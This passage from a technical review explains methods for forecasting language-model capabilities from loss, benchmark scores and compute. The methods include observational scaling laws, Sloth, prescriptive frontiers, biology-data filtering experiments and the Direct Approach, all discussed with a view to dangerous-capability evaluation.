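Scores would correlate somewhat with loss on any text, because better models tend to predict everything better. But the correlation weakened considerably when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with loss on web pages, or knowledge scores with loss on code, so the field of the text matters. For mathematics problems that the models solved by writing programs, scores correlated more strongly with loss on a mixture of code and mathematics papers than with loss on either alone.

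Even with a strong correlation across 31 models, the error for any one model can be large. The models in each pair below predict the text about equally well.

| Text | Model | Bits per character | Average score in that area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.316 | 32.0% |
| Python code | Falcon-40B | 0.320 | 20.7% |
| Python code | StarCoder2-15B | 0.238 | 47.6% |
| Python code | Jamba-52B | 0.244 | 35.1% |
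| Mathematics papers | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.420 | 49.4% |
| Mathematics papers | Yi-34B | 0.421 | 45.3% |

Huang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek trained its coding models on private data resembling the tests, but they had no reliable way to check. They tested models only before post-training, because fine-tuning on questions and answers makes a model worse at predicting arbitrary text. Domain loss therefore describes an earlier version of a model than the one people use.

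The line can't continue far towards weaker models. On code, the weakest model scored 8.5% at 0.393 bits per character and the strongest scored 52.0% at 0.225. A line through these two points reaches zero at about 0.43 bits, so it would predict a negative score for any model with a higher loss than that. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their finding may not hold for models in which the tested ability has not yet emerged. Anyone forecasting a new dangerous capability would be working with such models.

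In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with several newer coding models, which did not fit the line or show any clear relation. They then assembled a broader set of tests, with more programming languages and tasks in repairing and explaining code. They also briefly trained each model to answer in the expected format, since some had been losing marks for empty answers. With these changes, the logarithm of the score fell linearly as bits per character rose. The typical error was 0.057, compared with 0.115 for a line fitted to the scores themselves, but the first figure seems to be in units of log score, so the comparison is rough.

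If this relation is right, equal falls in bits per character multiply the score by equal factors. If one fall doubles a score from 10% to 20%, another of the same size would double it to 40%, whereas a straight line would predict 30%. The logarithmic fit was worse for individual tasks, especially code repair, and for the database language SQL. Xuyang and colleagues conclude that bits per character can't yet be used to predict scores accurately. Some scatter is to be expected, because the relation between loss and score depends on the training data.

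### Forecasting domain loss from general loss

Forecasting the domain loss itself is easier. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters on six datasets, one consisting entirely of code and others containing little or none. They measured each model's loss on the other datasets too, and found the kind of shifted power law that Mayilvahanan and colleagues later tested on thousands of checkpoints:

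L_domain = K × (L_general − E_general)^κ + E_domain

The two E terms are again the lowest losses that models trained on the general text could reach on each kind of text. A developer estimates both from scaling laws and fits K and κ to small models. The formula then converts a forecast of general loss into a forecast of domain loss.

When κ is above 1, returns diminish. With κ = 2 and K = 1, reducing the reducible general loss from 0.4 to 0.2 nats lowers the domain loss by 0.12 nats, but a further reduction to 0.1 lowers the domain loss by only 0.03. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found diminishing returns when models trained on text with little code had to predict code. E_domain can be well above the loss of a model trained on the domain itself, and then no amount of general text makes up for the missing domain text. For the correct answers to multiple-choice tests, κ was usually below 1,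 so each further fall in general loss brought a larger gain.

The curves usually held for models trained with 20 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. They also reduce the number of runs needed when the training data changes. With a full scaling law for one dataset and 8 small runs on another, the team could translate the law to the new dataset. The translated law explained about 99% of the variation in loss across 88 runs. Laws fitted to the 8 runs alone explained between 45% and 97.5%, depending on the dataset.

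Forecasts for specific tests were less accurate. The team predicted the loss of 3.3-billion-parameter models on the correct answers to four tests, either from compute alone or from the general loss of a similar model trained on other data.

| Test | Error using general loss | Error using compute alone |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| ARC-Easy | 10.2% | 14.3% |
| MMLU, humanities | 2.8% | 4.4% |
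| MMLU, science and mathematics | 6.4% | 5.9% |

The improvement over compute alone was modest, and a 10% error is large. At a loss of 1 nat, it is 0.1 nats, which changes the forecast score on a four-option test by about 17 percentage points near the midpoint of a sigmoid with steepness k = 10. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect the fits often fail because E_general and E_domain are hard to estimate.

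### What the average leaves out

A developer could correctly forecast the loss on virology papers and still not know what the model had learned. Suppose only 1% of the tokens carry the decisive reasoning, such as the diagnosis of a failed experiment, and the rest are grammar, stock phrases and general biology. The table compares two possible successors to the current model.

| Model | Loss on the ordinary 99% | Loss on the decisive 1% | Average loss |
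|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 1.98 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| Successor A | 1.98 | 0.10 | 1.96 |
| Successor B | 1.94 | 4.00 | 1.96 |

Successor A raises the probability of the correct decisive token from about 2% to 90%. Successor B still gives it about 2% but predicts all the other tokens slightly better. Both have an average loss of 1.96 nats, 2% below the current model's. Yet if a problem depends on five decisive tokens in a row, A gets all five right about 61% of the time and B about twice in a billion attempts.

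A fall of 0.04 nats is ten times the error of the best published loss forecasts, so a careful developer would notice it but couldn't tell which successor it came from. Real models usually improve on both kinds of token as they grow, which is probably why the correlations across models are so strong. But they may improve at different rates on the two kinds, and the ordinary tokens determine nearly all of the average loss.

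### Giving tokens different weights

One remedy is to count the decisive tokens more heavily, as Ge and colleagues do with their Capability Salience Vector:

C = −(1/N) × Σ w_i ln p_i

N is the number of characters in the text, p_i is the probability that the model assigns to token i, and w_i is the weight of that token. In the example above, a weight of 1 on the decisive tokens and 0 on the rest would separate A from B completely.

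A small language model with an added scoring layer assigns a weight to every token in the text. With these weights fixed, an algorithm fits a sigmoid that maps C to the benchmark scores of existing models. It then keeps the sigmoid fixed, adjusts the scoring layer to reduce the remaining error, and repeats both steps. In a puzzle about people swapping coloured balls, Ge and colleagues found high weights on tokens that a model can predict only by reasoning from the context.

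They fitted the weights mainly to smaller models and tested them on larger ones. The improvement over plain average loss was large on most benchmarks. The table converts their mean squared errors into typical errors in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Average loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 15.5 | 3.8 |
| BBH (hard reasoning) | 24.1 | 4.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27.3 | 7.9 |
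| HellaSwag (common sense) | 5.6 | 6.7 |

The comparison somewhat favors the method, because most of the 550 example texts came from the benchmarks themselves. The method also learns from models with known scores, so it can't supply weights for a virology skill that no model has. Experts would have to choose the decisive tokens for such a skill.

### Models trained without biology text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) show how much knowledge of one field can vary between otherwise similar models. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each and removed biology text from the training data of some. To find this text, they flagged every document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms. A strong filter removed all flagged documents, about 8% of those in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. A weak filter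 did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it kept flagged documents that a classifier judged harmless.

The team then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts related to biological weapons. Models can do well on it without knowing those facts, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone, and also reported scores on the remaining 868.

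| Training data | All questions | Without the guessable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 33.9% |

On the remaining 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above the 25% expected from random guessing and the filtered models scored 9 to 10 points above it, so filtering removed about half of the measurable knowledge. In a harder version, in which the models did not see the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no decline on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and the MMLU subjects outside biology.

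A forecaster could not have told from these models' size, training compute and general scores alone which of them had learned more about pathogens. Loss on virology papers would probably have distinguished them, because the filtered models were trained on far fewer of them. The experiment supports measuring knowledge of a field separately from general capability, but it compares scores rather than losses, so it does not show how closely domain loss would have tracked that knowledge.

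The filtered models could still use such facts when the prompt supplied them. On a separate set of 1,000 questions, they did well when given the abstract of a paper containing the answer. A high loss on virology papers is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, since a user could supply the papers or connect the model to a search tool. A developer could test for this by placing relevant papers in the context and measuring how much they reduce the loss on another paper from the same field.

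### From published protocols to practice

Low loss on published laboratory protocols doesn't show that a model could carry them out or guide someone else through them. Loss measures how well the model predicts each token given the true text before it. If the model would have chosen the wrong temperature in the third step, it is still given the correct one before it predicts the fourth. In a laboratory, the mistake would affect every later step. A model can also predict many steps from convention, because protocols in the same field tend to use the same phrases and quantities.

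Protocols mostly describe what worked. They seldom explain how the author noticed a contaminated culture or what they tried before finding the right conditions. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge, while causing harm may also require interpreting images and using tools.

Text that people write while solving problems would be a better guide to capability. Programmers already produce a lot of it, because the history of a software project often contains the faulty code, the error report and the repair. For laboratory work, an evaluator could use notebooks that include failed attempts, or record experts thinking aloud as they work and transcribe what they say.

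The amount of transcript text needed may be manageable. In Huang and colleagues' data, the correlation between loss on web text and knowledge scores stopped improving at about 3 million characters, which is roughly 500,000 words, or 55 hours of speech at 150 words a minute. Evaluators would have to keep the transcripts out of every training set, because a model that had memorized them would have a low loss without having the skill. Transcripts about dangerous work could also help someone do harm, so evaluators could let only a few people see them.

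Everyday speech would dominate the average loss on these transcripts too. To avoid this, experts could write two endings for the same passage, one with the right judgement and one with a plausible mistake, and the evaluator could compare their probabilities:

margin = ln p(right) − ln p(wrong)

Both endings follow the same text, so the loss on that text cancels out. If a model gives the right diagnosis a probability of 0.02 and the wrong one 0.04, the margin is −0.69. If a later model gives them 0.10 and 0.05, the margin is +0.69. A developer could track the margin across small models before any of them gives good advice, although the probability of a plausible wrong answer may not follow a smooth trend.

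Writing such material takes expert time. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 for the WMDP datasets and questions, which cover only facts that are harmless in themselves. Even with such material, the margin wouldn't show how often a person following the model's advice would succeed. Researchers can measure that only by watching people try, as in laboratory trials with novices.

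## Observational scaling laws: forecasting from existing models

Developers have released hundreds of models whose scores on standard tests are public, so a forecaster doesn't have to train any. They belong to many families, each a series of models built in much the same way at different sizes. The same amount of compute produces much better models in some families than in others, so a single curve from compute to score fits them badly. An observational scaling law avoids this problem by using each model's test scores to measure its general ability, then forecasting other scores from that ability.

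### Three abilities from eight tests

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analyzes the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models, then the one that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounts for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together account for about 97%.

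The first component is roughly an average of all eight scores, so it measures general ability. The second emphasizes mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming. Call a model's values on them S₁, S₂ and S₃. Within a family f, each rises approximately in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C:

S_k = θ_{f,k} × log C + ν_{f,k}

The constants θ and ν describe how efficiently the family turns compute into ability k. This line explained more than 90% of the variation within each family for the first component, but it fit the other two less closely.

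The last step is a sigmoid from the three abilities to the score Y on the task of interest:

Y = σ(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + w₀), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The weights w are the same for every model family, so the method assumes that two models with the same three abilities will get the same score on the new task, no matter how their developers trained them.

### A forecast for Llama-2-70B

Ruan and colleagues forecast performance on GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the worked examples in the prompt spell out each step of the reasoning. They left GSM8K out of the general tests used for this forecast because including it would have made the forecasting too easy. They fitted the weights on models trained with at most 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is the compute used for Llama-2-7B and a tenth of that used for Llama-2-70B.

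Each ability is a weighted sum of test scores, so multiplying out the equation gives a single weight for each test. The table shows the published weights applied to Llama-2-70B.

| Test | Score | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.698 | 5.03 | 3.512 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.673 | 2.04 | 1.373 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.873 | −0.10 | −0.087 |
| Winogrande (pronoun puzzles) | 0.837 | 0.96 | 0.804 |
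| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.449 | 1.75 | 0.786 |
| XWinograd (pronoun puzzles in several languages) | 0.825 | −2.39 | −1.971 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0.299 | 2.58 | 0.771 |

The products add up to 5.188. Adding the constant, −4.77, gives 0.418, and σ(0.418) is 0.60, so the forecast score is 60%. Scores on these tests tend to rise together, so the fit can balance a large positive weight on one test with a negative weight on another. The negative weight on XWinograd therefore doesn't mean that knowing more languages makes a model worse at arithmetic.

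For the Llama-2 family, Ruan and colleagues also express the result in terms of compute:

Y = σ(2.04 × log₁₀(C / 10^21) − 5.53)

This gives 61% for Llama-2-70B. The close agreement isn't independent evidence, because fitting a line to the family takes at least two of its models and only the smallest was below the cutoff. The line is mainly useful for putting any model in a common unit, the compute a Llama-2 model would need to get the same forecast.

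| Model | Actual compute (FLOP) | Forecast from its test scores | Forecast from compute, using the Llama-2 line | Llama-2-equivalent compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 8.4 × 10^23 | 60% | 61% | 8.2 × 10^23 |
| BLOOM-176B | 3.9 × 10^23 | 9% | 44% | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| Phi-2 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 69% | 6% | 1.3 × 10^24 |

BLOOM, an early multilingual model, performs like a Llama-2 model trained with a tenth as much compute, while Phi-2, a small model whose training data included machine-written text, performs like one trained with 56 times as much. Ruan and colleagues point out that Phi's compute figure omits the compute used to generate that text, which probably explains part of the gap. Even so, a forecaster who knew only the two models' training compute would have ranked them in the wrong order.

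### Tests on held-out models

The cutoff left 47 models for fitting and 30 for testing. Ruan and colleagues first forecast performance on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had classed as emergent. These forecasts were much more accurate than forecasts from compute alone, and the apparent jumps turned out to be sigmoids of different steepness. The table shows where the fitted curves for Llama-2 models reach 50%, and how much more compute it takes to go from 10% to 90%.

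| Task | Compute for a score of 50% (FLOP) | Increase in compute from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit subtraction | 4.2 × 10^22 | 6-fold |
| Two-digit multiplication | 1.0 × 10^23 | 95-fold |
| Unscrambling words | 1.1 × 10^24 | 160-fold |
| Answering questions in Persian | 4.3 × 10^24 | 80-fold |

If each model in a family uses ten times the compute of the previous one, accuracy on subtraction could jump from 10% to over 90% between one model and the next. Using many families provides enough models in between to show the curve.

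Ruan and colleagues published the fitted equations in May 2024 and checked them four months later on 20 newer models, including the largest Llama 3.1 model. That model was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 450 times the usual cutoff. They had used a cutoff one quarter as large for the two arithmetic tasks, so for those tasks the model was about 1,800 times above it. The forecasts for the four tasks remained accurate.

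These factors overstate how far ahead the method can forecast, because the forecaster measured the new model's abilities with the standard tests after its developer had trained it, rather than predicting them from its compute. A compute cutoff also doesn't keep capable models out of the fit. Phi-2 is well below the cutoff, yet the equation gives it a higher GSM8K score than Llama-2-70B, which is above it. Ruan and colleagues therefore also tried holding out the models that scored best on the target task. In seven of the eight set-ups, some with compute cutoffs and some with score cutoffs, predicting from the three abilities gave much lower errors than predicting from compute.

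For one of their additional tasks, converting text into phonetic symbols, the forecast had roughly the right shape but did not match the actual trend. They suspect that the general tests don't cover the abilities this task needs. Forecasts of a dangerous skill could fail in the same way if the skill depends on something that exams and coding puzzles don't measure, such as noticing that an experiment has gone wrong.

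Ruan and colleagues forecast how well models would perform as agents, acting over many steps to complete a task, on two collections of tests, AgentBench and AgentBoard. They held out the top tenth of models, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The forecasts were accurate even though the other models scored more than 10 percentage points lower. Scores on HumanEval, a programming test, had a large weight in both equations, so programming ability seems to matter a great deal for agents. When they held out the top fifth of models on AgentBench instead, the forecasts were somewhat too low. The developers of GPT-4 and Claude 2 had not published compute figures, so we don't know how far these forecasts extrapolated in compute.

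### How much a better prompt will add

The same method can forecast the benefit of a technique applied after pretraining. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to GSM8K scores without chain-of-thought prompting, another to scores with it, and a third to scores with self-consistency, in which the model answers five times and the most common answer counts. For Llama-2 models, the curves give these scores:

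| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 17% |
| Chain of thought | 17% | 61% |
| Chain of thought with self-consistency | 18% | 66% |

Chain-of-thought prompting adds about 10 points for the small model and 44 for the large one. A developer who tried it only on a small model and expected the same gain at every size would badly underestimate the large model's gain. On models released later, the forecasts for direct answers were slightly off but still more accurate than forecasts based on compute.

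These experiments cover only prompting methods. Ruan and colleagues leave fine-tuning and using more inference compute to future work, so a developer who improves a model through extensive reinforcement learning can't assume that the same curves apply.

The method is cheap enough for people who can't train models. Ruan and colleagues searched for small sets of models that represent the full range of abilities, and found that 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47. An academic group or a government institute could run a new benchmark on 12 public models to forecast how stronger models will do on it.

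### What happens to the loss

None of these forecasts uses the pretraining loss. To see why they can do without it, suppose that the reducible loss within one family follows a power law in compute, L − E = a × C^(−b). Solving for log C and substituting it into the line for each ability gives

S_k = constant − (θ_{f,k} / b) × log(L − E)

Within a family, each halving of the reducible loss adds the same amount to an ability, so a developer who keeps the recipe fixed could forecast from either the loss or the ability. Between families, the constants relating loss to ability differ, and the losses often aren't comparable. Test scores already include the effect of the training data on what the model can do, and that effect is what makes predicting scores from loss so unreliable.

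This suggests that loss is a convenient intermediary but not a necessary one. Ruan and colleagues compared their method with forecasts from compute and model size, not from loss, so their result doesn't prove that test scores predict better than loss. But it agrees with *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, which found that average loss added nothing once a forecaster had a model's earlier scores.

Forecasting without the loss is harder when the model hasn't been trained yet. A developer can forecast a planned model's loss from small runs, but can't test its abilities before training it. The forecaster has to extrapolate from the relationship between compute and ability within the model's family, and most families have only three to five models. Ruan and colleagues found that extrapolating scores from compute within one family usually takes at least five models, and even then is unreliable. With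 the Qwen1.5 family, they got an accurate forecast on one task and a poor one on another, and the same happened with OPT.

### Sloth: one small model per family

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, try to forecast a model that nobody has trained yet. They assume that the benchmarks measure a few underlying skills and that every family improves at each skill at the same rate, but from a different starting point. With N parameters and D training tokens, the level of skill k in family f is

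skill_k = a_{f,k} + b_k log N + c_k log D + d_k (log N × log D)

Only the starting point a_{f,k} depends on the family, so a forecaster can learn the slopes from other families and needs only one model from the new family to find its starting point. The formula also treats parameters and tokens separately, so two models trained with the same compute can have different skills. A second equation converts the skills into scores on each benchmark, much as in Ruan and colleagues' method.

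Maia Polo and colleagues collected data on 30 model families and 12 benchmarks. They left out one family at a time, gave the method only the scores of that family's smallest model, and forecast the scores of its larger models. These forecasts often had lower errors than forecasts based on compute alone, and grouping benchmarks into skills usually worked at least as well as fitting each benchmark separately.

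When the team allowed three skills, they labelled them reasoning, knowledge and instruction following, based on which benchmarks depended most on each. Reasoning rose mainly with model size and only slightly with the amount of training text, while knowledge rose strongly with both. Instruction following depended much more on whether the developer had fine-tuned the model to follow instructions. The labels are the team's interpretation, and the third label no longer fitted when they allowed four skills.

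They also forecast Llama-3-70B's score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark that was not among the 12. They estimated the model's skills without using any of its scores, then converted that estimate to a HumanEval score with a curve fitted to other models. They describe the forecast's accuracy as decent. Llama-3-70B used about nine times the compute of Llama-3-8B, the smaller model in its family, so this forecast extrapolated much less far than the tests by Ruan and colleagues, which covered a 450-fold range. But a developer could have made it before the large run.

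If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is 63% when p = 1% and k = 100. Maia Polo and colleagues also used models' forecast skills to estimate p for each of a set of mathematics problems, and accurately predicted how the success rates of three held-out models would rise with more attempts. Repeated attempts matter for misuse when a person can easily check the answers, because a model that usually fails may still be useful to someone who can try a hundred times.

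The main weakness of Sloth is the starting point a_{f,k}, which accounts for everything the formula leaves out, including data quality and post-training. It can be estimated from one small model only if the developer trains the large model in the same way. A developer who adds more mathematics text, or a new kind of reinforcement learning, partway up the range of model sizes has in effect started a new family. Maia Polo and colleagues tried giving all families the same starting point, which would remove the need for a small model, but this worked well only on some benchmarks.

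### The best score for a given amount of compute

A regulator may care less about the typical model than about the best one that somebody could build with a given amount of compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate this upper boundary directly. They combined about 5,000 existing evaluations with more than 2,000 new ones, covering models from 2022 to 2026, nearly all of them post-trained. For each of six benchmarks they fitted

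q(C) = y₀ + H × σ(a + b log₁₀ C)

where C is the pretraining compute of the underlying base model, y₀ is the lowest value of the curve and H is its height. They chose the constants so that about 98% of models at each level of compute fall below the curve. To do this, the fit penalizes a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it (0.98 against 0.02).

At 10^24 FLOP, the boundary is 83% on IFEval (instruction following), 70% on BBH (hard reasoning tasks), 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), 54% on MATH Level 5 (difficult mathematics problems) and 42% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

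Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the boundary stays the same as methods improve. They divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods up to March 2025, fitted the boundary on one period and tested it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Even a fall from 98% to 96%, however, would mean that twice as many models as expected exceed the boundary.

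Mathematics was the main exception. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, while on MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. These figures hold the number of parameters fixed rather than compute, so longer training probably explains some of the rise. Better data and post-training evidently contributed too, because the boundary for a given amount of compute also moved. A forecast from 2022 or 2023 that treated the boundary as fixed would have missed most of the progress small models made in mathematics.

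Zhang and colleagues tested each curve only where the compute of the old and new models overlapped, so their results concern stability over time and provide little evidence about larger models. They also warn that a new kind of training recipe could raise the boundary, and that researchers would learn this only when new models started to exceed it.

The boundary also leaves out exceptional models by design. Zhang and colleagues mention a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B that scored 83% on BBH, while the next best model built on the same base scored 36%. They did not investigate the cause, but note that such isolated results can come from overfitting to the benchmark or from leaked test questions. Ignoring outliers makes sense for a developer planning a budget, but a regulator might want to look into them, since a single model with a dangerous skill can cause harm.

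### One number for general ability

In Zhang and colleagues' own data, the first three principal components explained about 95% of the variation, but only the first had a boundary that clearly rose with compute. More compute therefore reliably raised general ability, while a model family's particular strengths depended on other choices.

Ruan and colleagues found that their first principal component rose smoothly over at least five orders of magnitude of compute, which supports using a single number to track overall progress. Individual benchmarks are useful over a narrower range, because small models all score near chance on MMLU and large ones all do well on HellaSwag. The research organization Epoch AI publishes one such measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks to compare models tested on different ones.

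A single index cannot forecast a skill that varies independently of general ability. On the HumanEval coding test, Phi-2 scores 49% and BLOOM 12%. On the multilingual XWinograd test, BLOOM scores 74% and Phi-2 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options. An index that ranks either model above the other will therefore wrongly predict which does better on one of these tests.

### Training for the test

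The methods above all treat benchmark scores as measures of ability. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that scores also reflect how much a model has trained on the kind of task being tested. For example, a developer may add multiple-choice exam questions to the pretraining text. This raises the score, but it isn't cheating, since the test's own questions can be left out of the training text.

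To correct for this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tune every model on the same task-related data before testing it. Older and newer models then follow the same scaling law on MMLU, whereas without the correction newer models appear to get more out of their compute. Accuracy also starts to rise in much smaller models, and cases of emergence largely disappear, including some that the choice of metric could not explain.

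This complicates observational forecasts. If developers train new models on exam-style questions, scores on the general tests will rise, and a law fitted to older models will overestimate how well the new ones do on tasks they weren't trained for. Some of what Ruan and colleagues call a family's efficiency may also just be how much its models were trained on such questions. Their method does not correct for this, and they acknowledge that it also ignores leaked test questions.

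Data filtering can produce a similar error for dangerous skills. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained with and without biology text had nearly the same general scores, so an observational law would give them about the same forecast. Conversely, the law could underestimate the dangerous skills of a model fine-tuned on pathogen research if the fine-tuning left its general scores unchanged.

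### When no model has the skill

A forecaster needs some models that have begun to show the skill to fit the final sigmoid, but their scores can still be low. On the fitted curve for Persian questions, a Llama-2 model at the cutoff would score about 2%, and reaching 50% would take 51 times as much compute. Ruan and colleagues still forecast the rise quite well, although they warn that forecasts are less certain when only a few models score above chance, as on this task.

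If every model scores zero on the target task, the forecaster can't tell when the score will rise. Two-step forecasts have the same problem. The forecaster also can't tell which general abilities matter for the task, because every model has the same target score, however much their general abilities differ.

Fine-tuning weak models on the task, as Snell and colleagues did in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, may provide some of the missing evidence. A forecaster could in principle fit an observational law to the fine-tuned models' scores. The law would then describe what models can do after specialised training, which is reasonable to forecast if the worry is that someone will fine-tune an open model for harm. For a dangerous skill, though, getting enough data points to fit the law would mean teaching the skill to a dozen or more public models.

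## The distinguishability argument: from reducible loss to human-level performance

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) argue that a model whose text is close enough to human text must be able to do what the human writers could do, and they use the pretraining loss to calculate how close it must be. Unlike an observational law, this method, called the Direct Approach, doesn't need any models that have begun to show the skill being predicted. Barnett and Besiroglu were mainly interested in transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, but the argument applies to any task that people carry out in text.

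### Evidence per token

Imagine a judge who reads a text one token at a time and has to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. An ideal judge knows the probability p that a human author would write each token next, and the probability q that the model would. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.4, the token counts as evidence for a human author with a weight of ln(0.5/0.4), or 0.22 nats. Averaged over human text, the weight is

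average of ln(p/q) = average of (−ln q) − average of (−ln p)

The first term on the right is the model's loss, and the second is the text's own unpredictability. The difference between them, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, equals the reducible loss. Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.25 nats per token with the constants Hoffmann and colleagues published.

The judge starts undecided, adds up the evidence and stops on reaching a chosen level of confidence, γ, in either answer. For a confidence of 90%, the odds must reach 9 to 1, which takes ln 9, or 2.20 nats. The judge ends up right 90% of the time and wrong 10% of the time, so the total at the end averages 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20, or 1.76 nats. Dividing by the evidence per token gives the expected number of tokens:

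K = (2γ − 1) × ln(γ/(1 − γ)) / (L − E)

For Chinchilla, K is 1.76/0.247, or about 7 tokens. A confidence of 99% would take about 18.

This test, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, was designed for independent samples, but tokens in a text are not independent. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore treat language as stationary and ergodic, which roughly means that its statistics stay the same throughout and a long enough sample represents the whole. The evidence then builds up at a steady average rate, and the formula still holds.

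### From an ideal judge to a human one

A human expert doesn't know p and q. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a person needs more tokens than the ideal judge by a constant factor, called the slowdown. For example, someone who notices only a fiftieth of the relevant evidence has a slowdown of 50. A model's k-performance is the number of tokens that a human judge with a given slowdown needs. With a slowdown of 53, the median in Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model*, Chinchilla's k-performance is about 380 tokens, or 280 words.

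In this theory, a model matches people at a task once its k-performance exceeds the length of the task. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a chess program that a grandmaster needs 250 moves, on average, to tell from another grandmaster. Since most games are much shorter, the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster.

The argument assumes that if a model's output can't be distinguished from that of the experts it imitates, the model is at least as competent as they are. If it were worse, its mistakes would make its output distinguishable from theirs. The threshold doesn't depend on how well people predict the next token, a task language models do better than people.

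A model can be competent without being indistinguishable from a person. A Go program, for example, can play far better than any person in a style that nobody would mistake for a person's. Developers may also find a way to produce competence that takes less compute than imitating human text. The compute needed for indistinguishability is therefore an upper bound on the compute needed for competence, provided that the scaling law holds far beyond the models used to fit it.

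### The compute for 10,000 tokens

Suppose the task is to write a scientific paper of 10,000 tokens. For a judge with a slowdown of 53.1, the reducible loss must fall to

1.76 × 53.1 / 10,000 = 0.0093 nats

A reducible loss of 0.0093 nats is about a twenty-sixth of Chinchilla's. When a developer divides compute optimally between parameters and data, the Chinchilla law with its original constants attributes 0.0042 nats of this loss to limited model size and 0.0051 to limited data. Reaching these values requires 4.6 × 10^14 parameters and 3.3 × 10^17 tokens, or 9 × 10^32 FLOP by the rule C = 6ND.

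With the constants Besiroglu and colleagues refitted in 2024, the same target takes 2.4 × 10^14 parameters, 3.0 × 10^15 tokens and 4 × 10^30 FLOP, about 200 times less compute. The refitted data term falls much faster as the training set grows, and extrapolating this far magnifies the difference. Even the lower figure is more than 100,000 times the compute used to train the largest Llama 3 model.

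The answer depends even more on the judge. The table shows the compute for 10,000 tokens at three values of the slowdown.

| Slowdown | Reducible loss needed (nats) | Compute, original constants (FLOP) | Compute, refitted constants (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.84 | 0.0017 | 5 × 10^37 | 6 × 10^34 |
| 53.1 | 0.0093 | 9 × 10^32 | 4 × 10^30 |
| 290 | 0.051 | 1 × 10^28 | 3 × 10^26 |

These values are the 15th percentile, median and 85th percentile of Epoch AI's estimate, which came from an internal poll. With the refitted constants, the same task requires about eight times the compute of the largest Llama 3 model if the judge is the slowest one, and 2 × 10^40 FLOP if the judge is ideal.

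The poll also covered the k-performance needed for transformative AI, with an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. This range is loosely based on the length of a typical scientific manuscript, which Epoch AI puts at 5,600 tokens. The value chosen within it greatly affects the compute required, because k-performance grows only as C^0.15 with the original constants and C^0.18 with the refitted ones. A task ten times as long takes about 3 million times the compute with the original constants and 400,000 times with the refitted ones.

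Convergence Analysis, a research group, reran a version of Epoch AI's code with both sets of constants. The median compute requirement for transformative AI fell from 10^36 FLOP to 10^34. It fell further, to 10^33, with a fit that included five outliers Besiroglu and colleagues had left out. Because five of 245 data points can change the estimate tenfold, the method can't give a precise compute figure.

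Besiroglu and colleagues estimate E, the text's own unpredictability, with a standard error of 0.03 nats, more than three times the reducible loss that the 10,000-token target allows. If the true E is 0.03 nats below the estimate, a model that seems to meet the target actually has a reducible loss of 0.039 nats, and the same judge would need only about 2,400 tokens.

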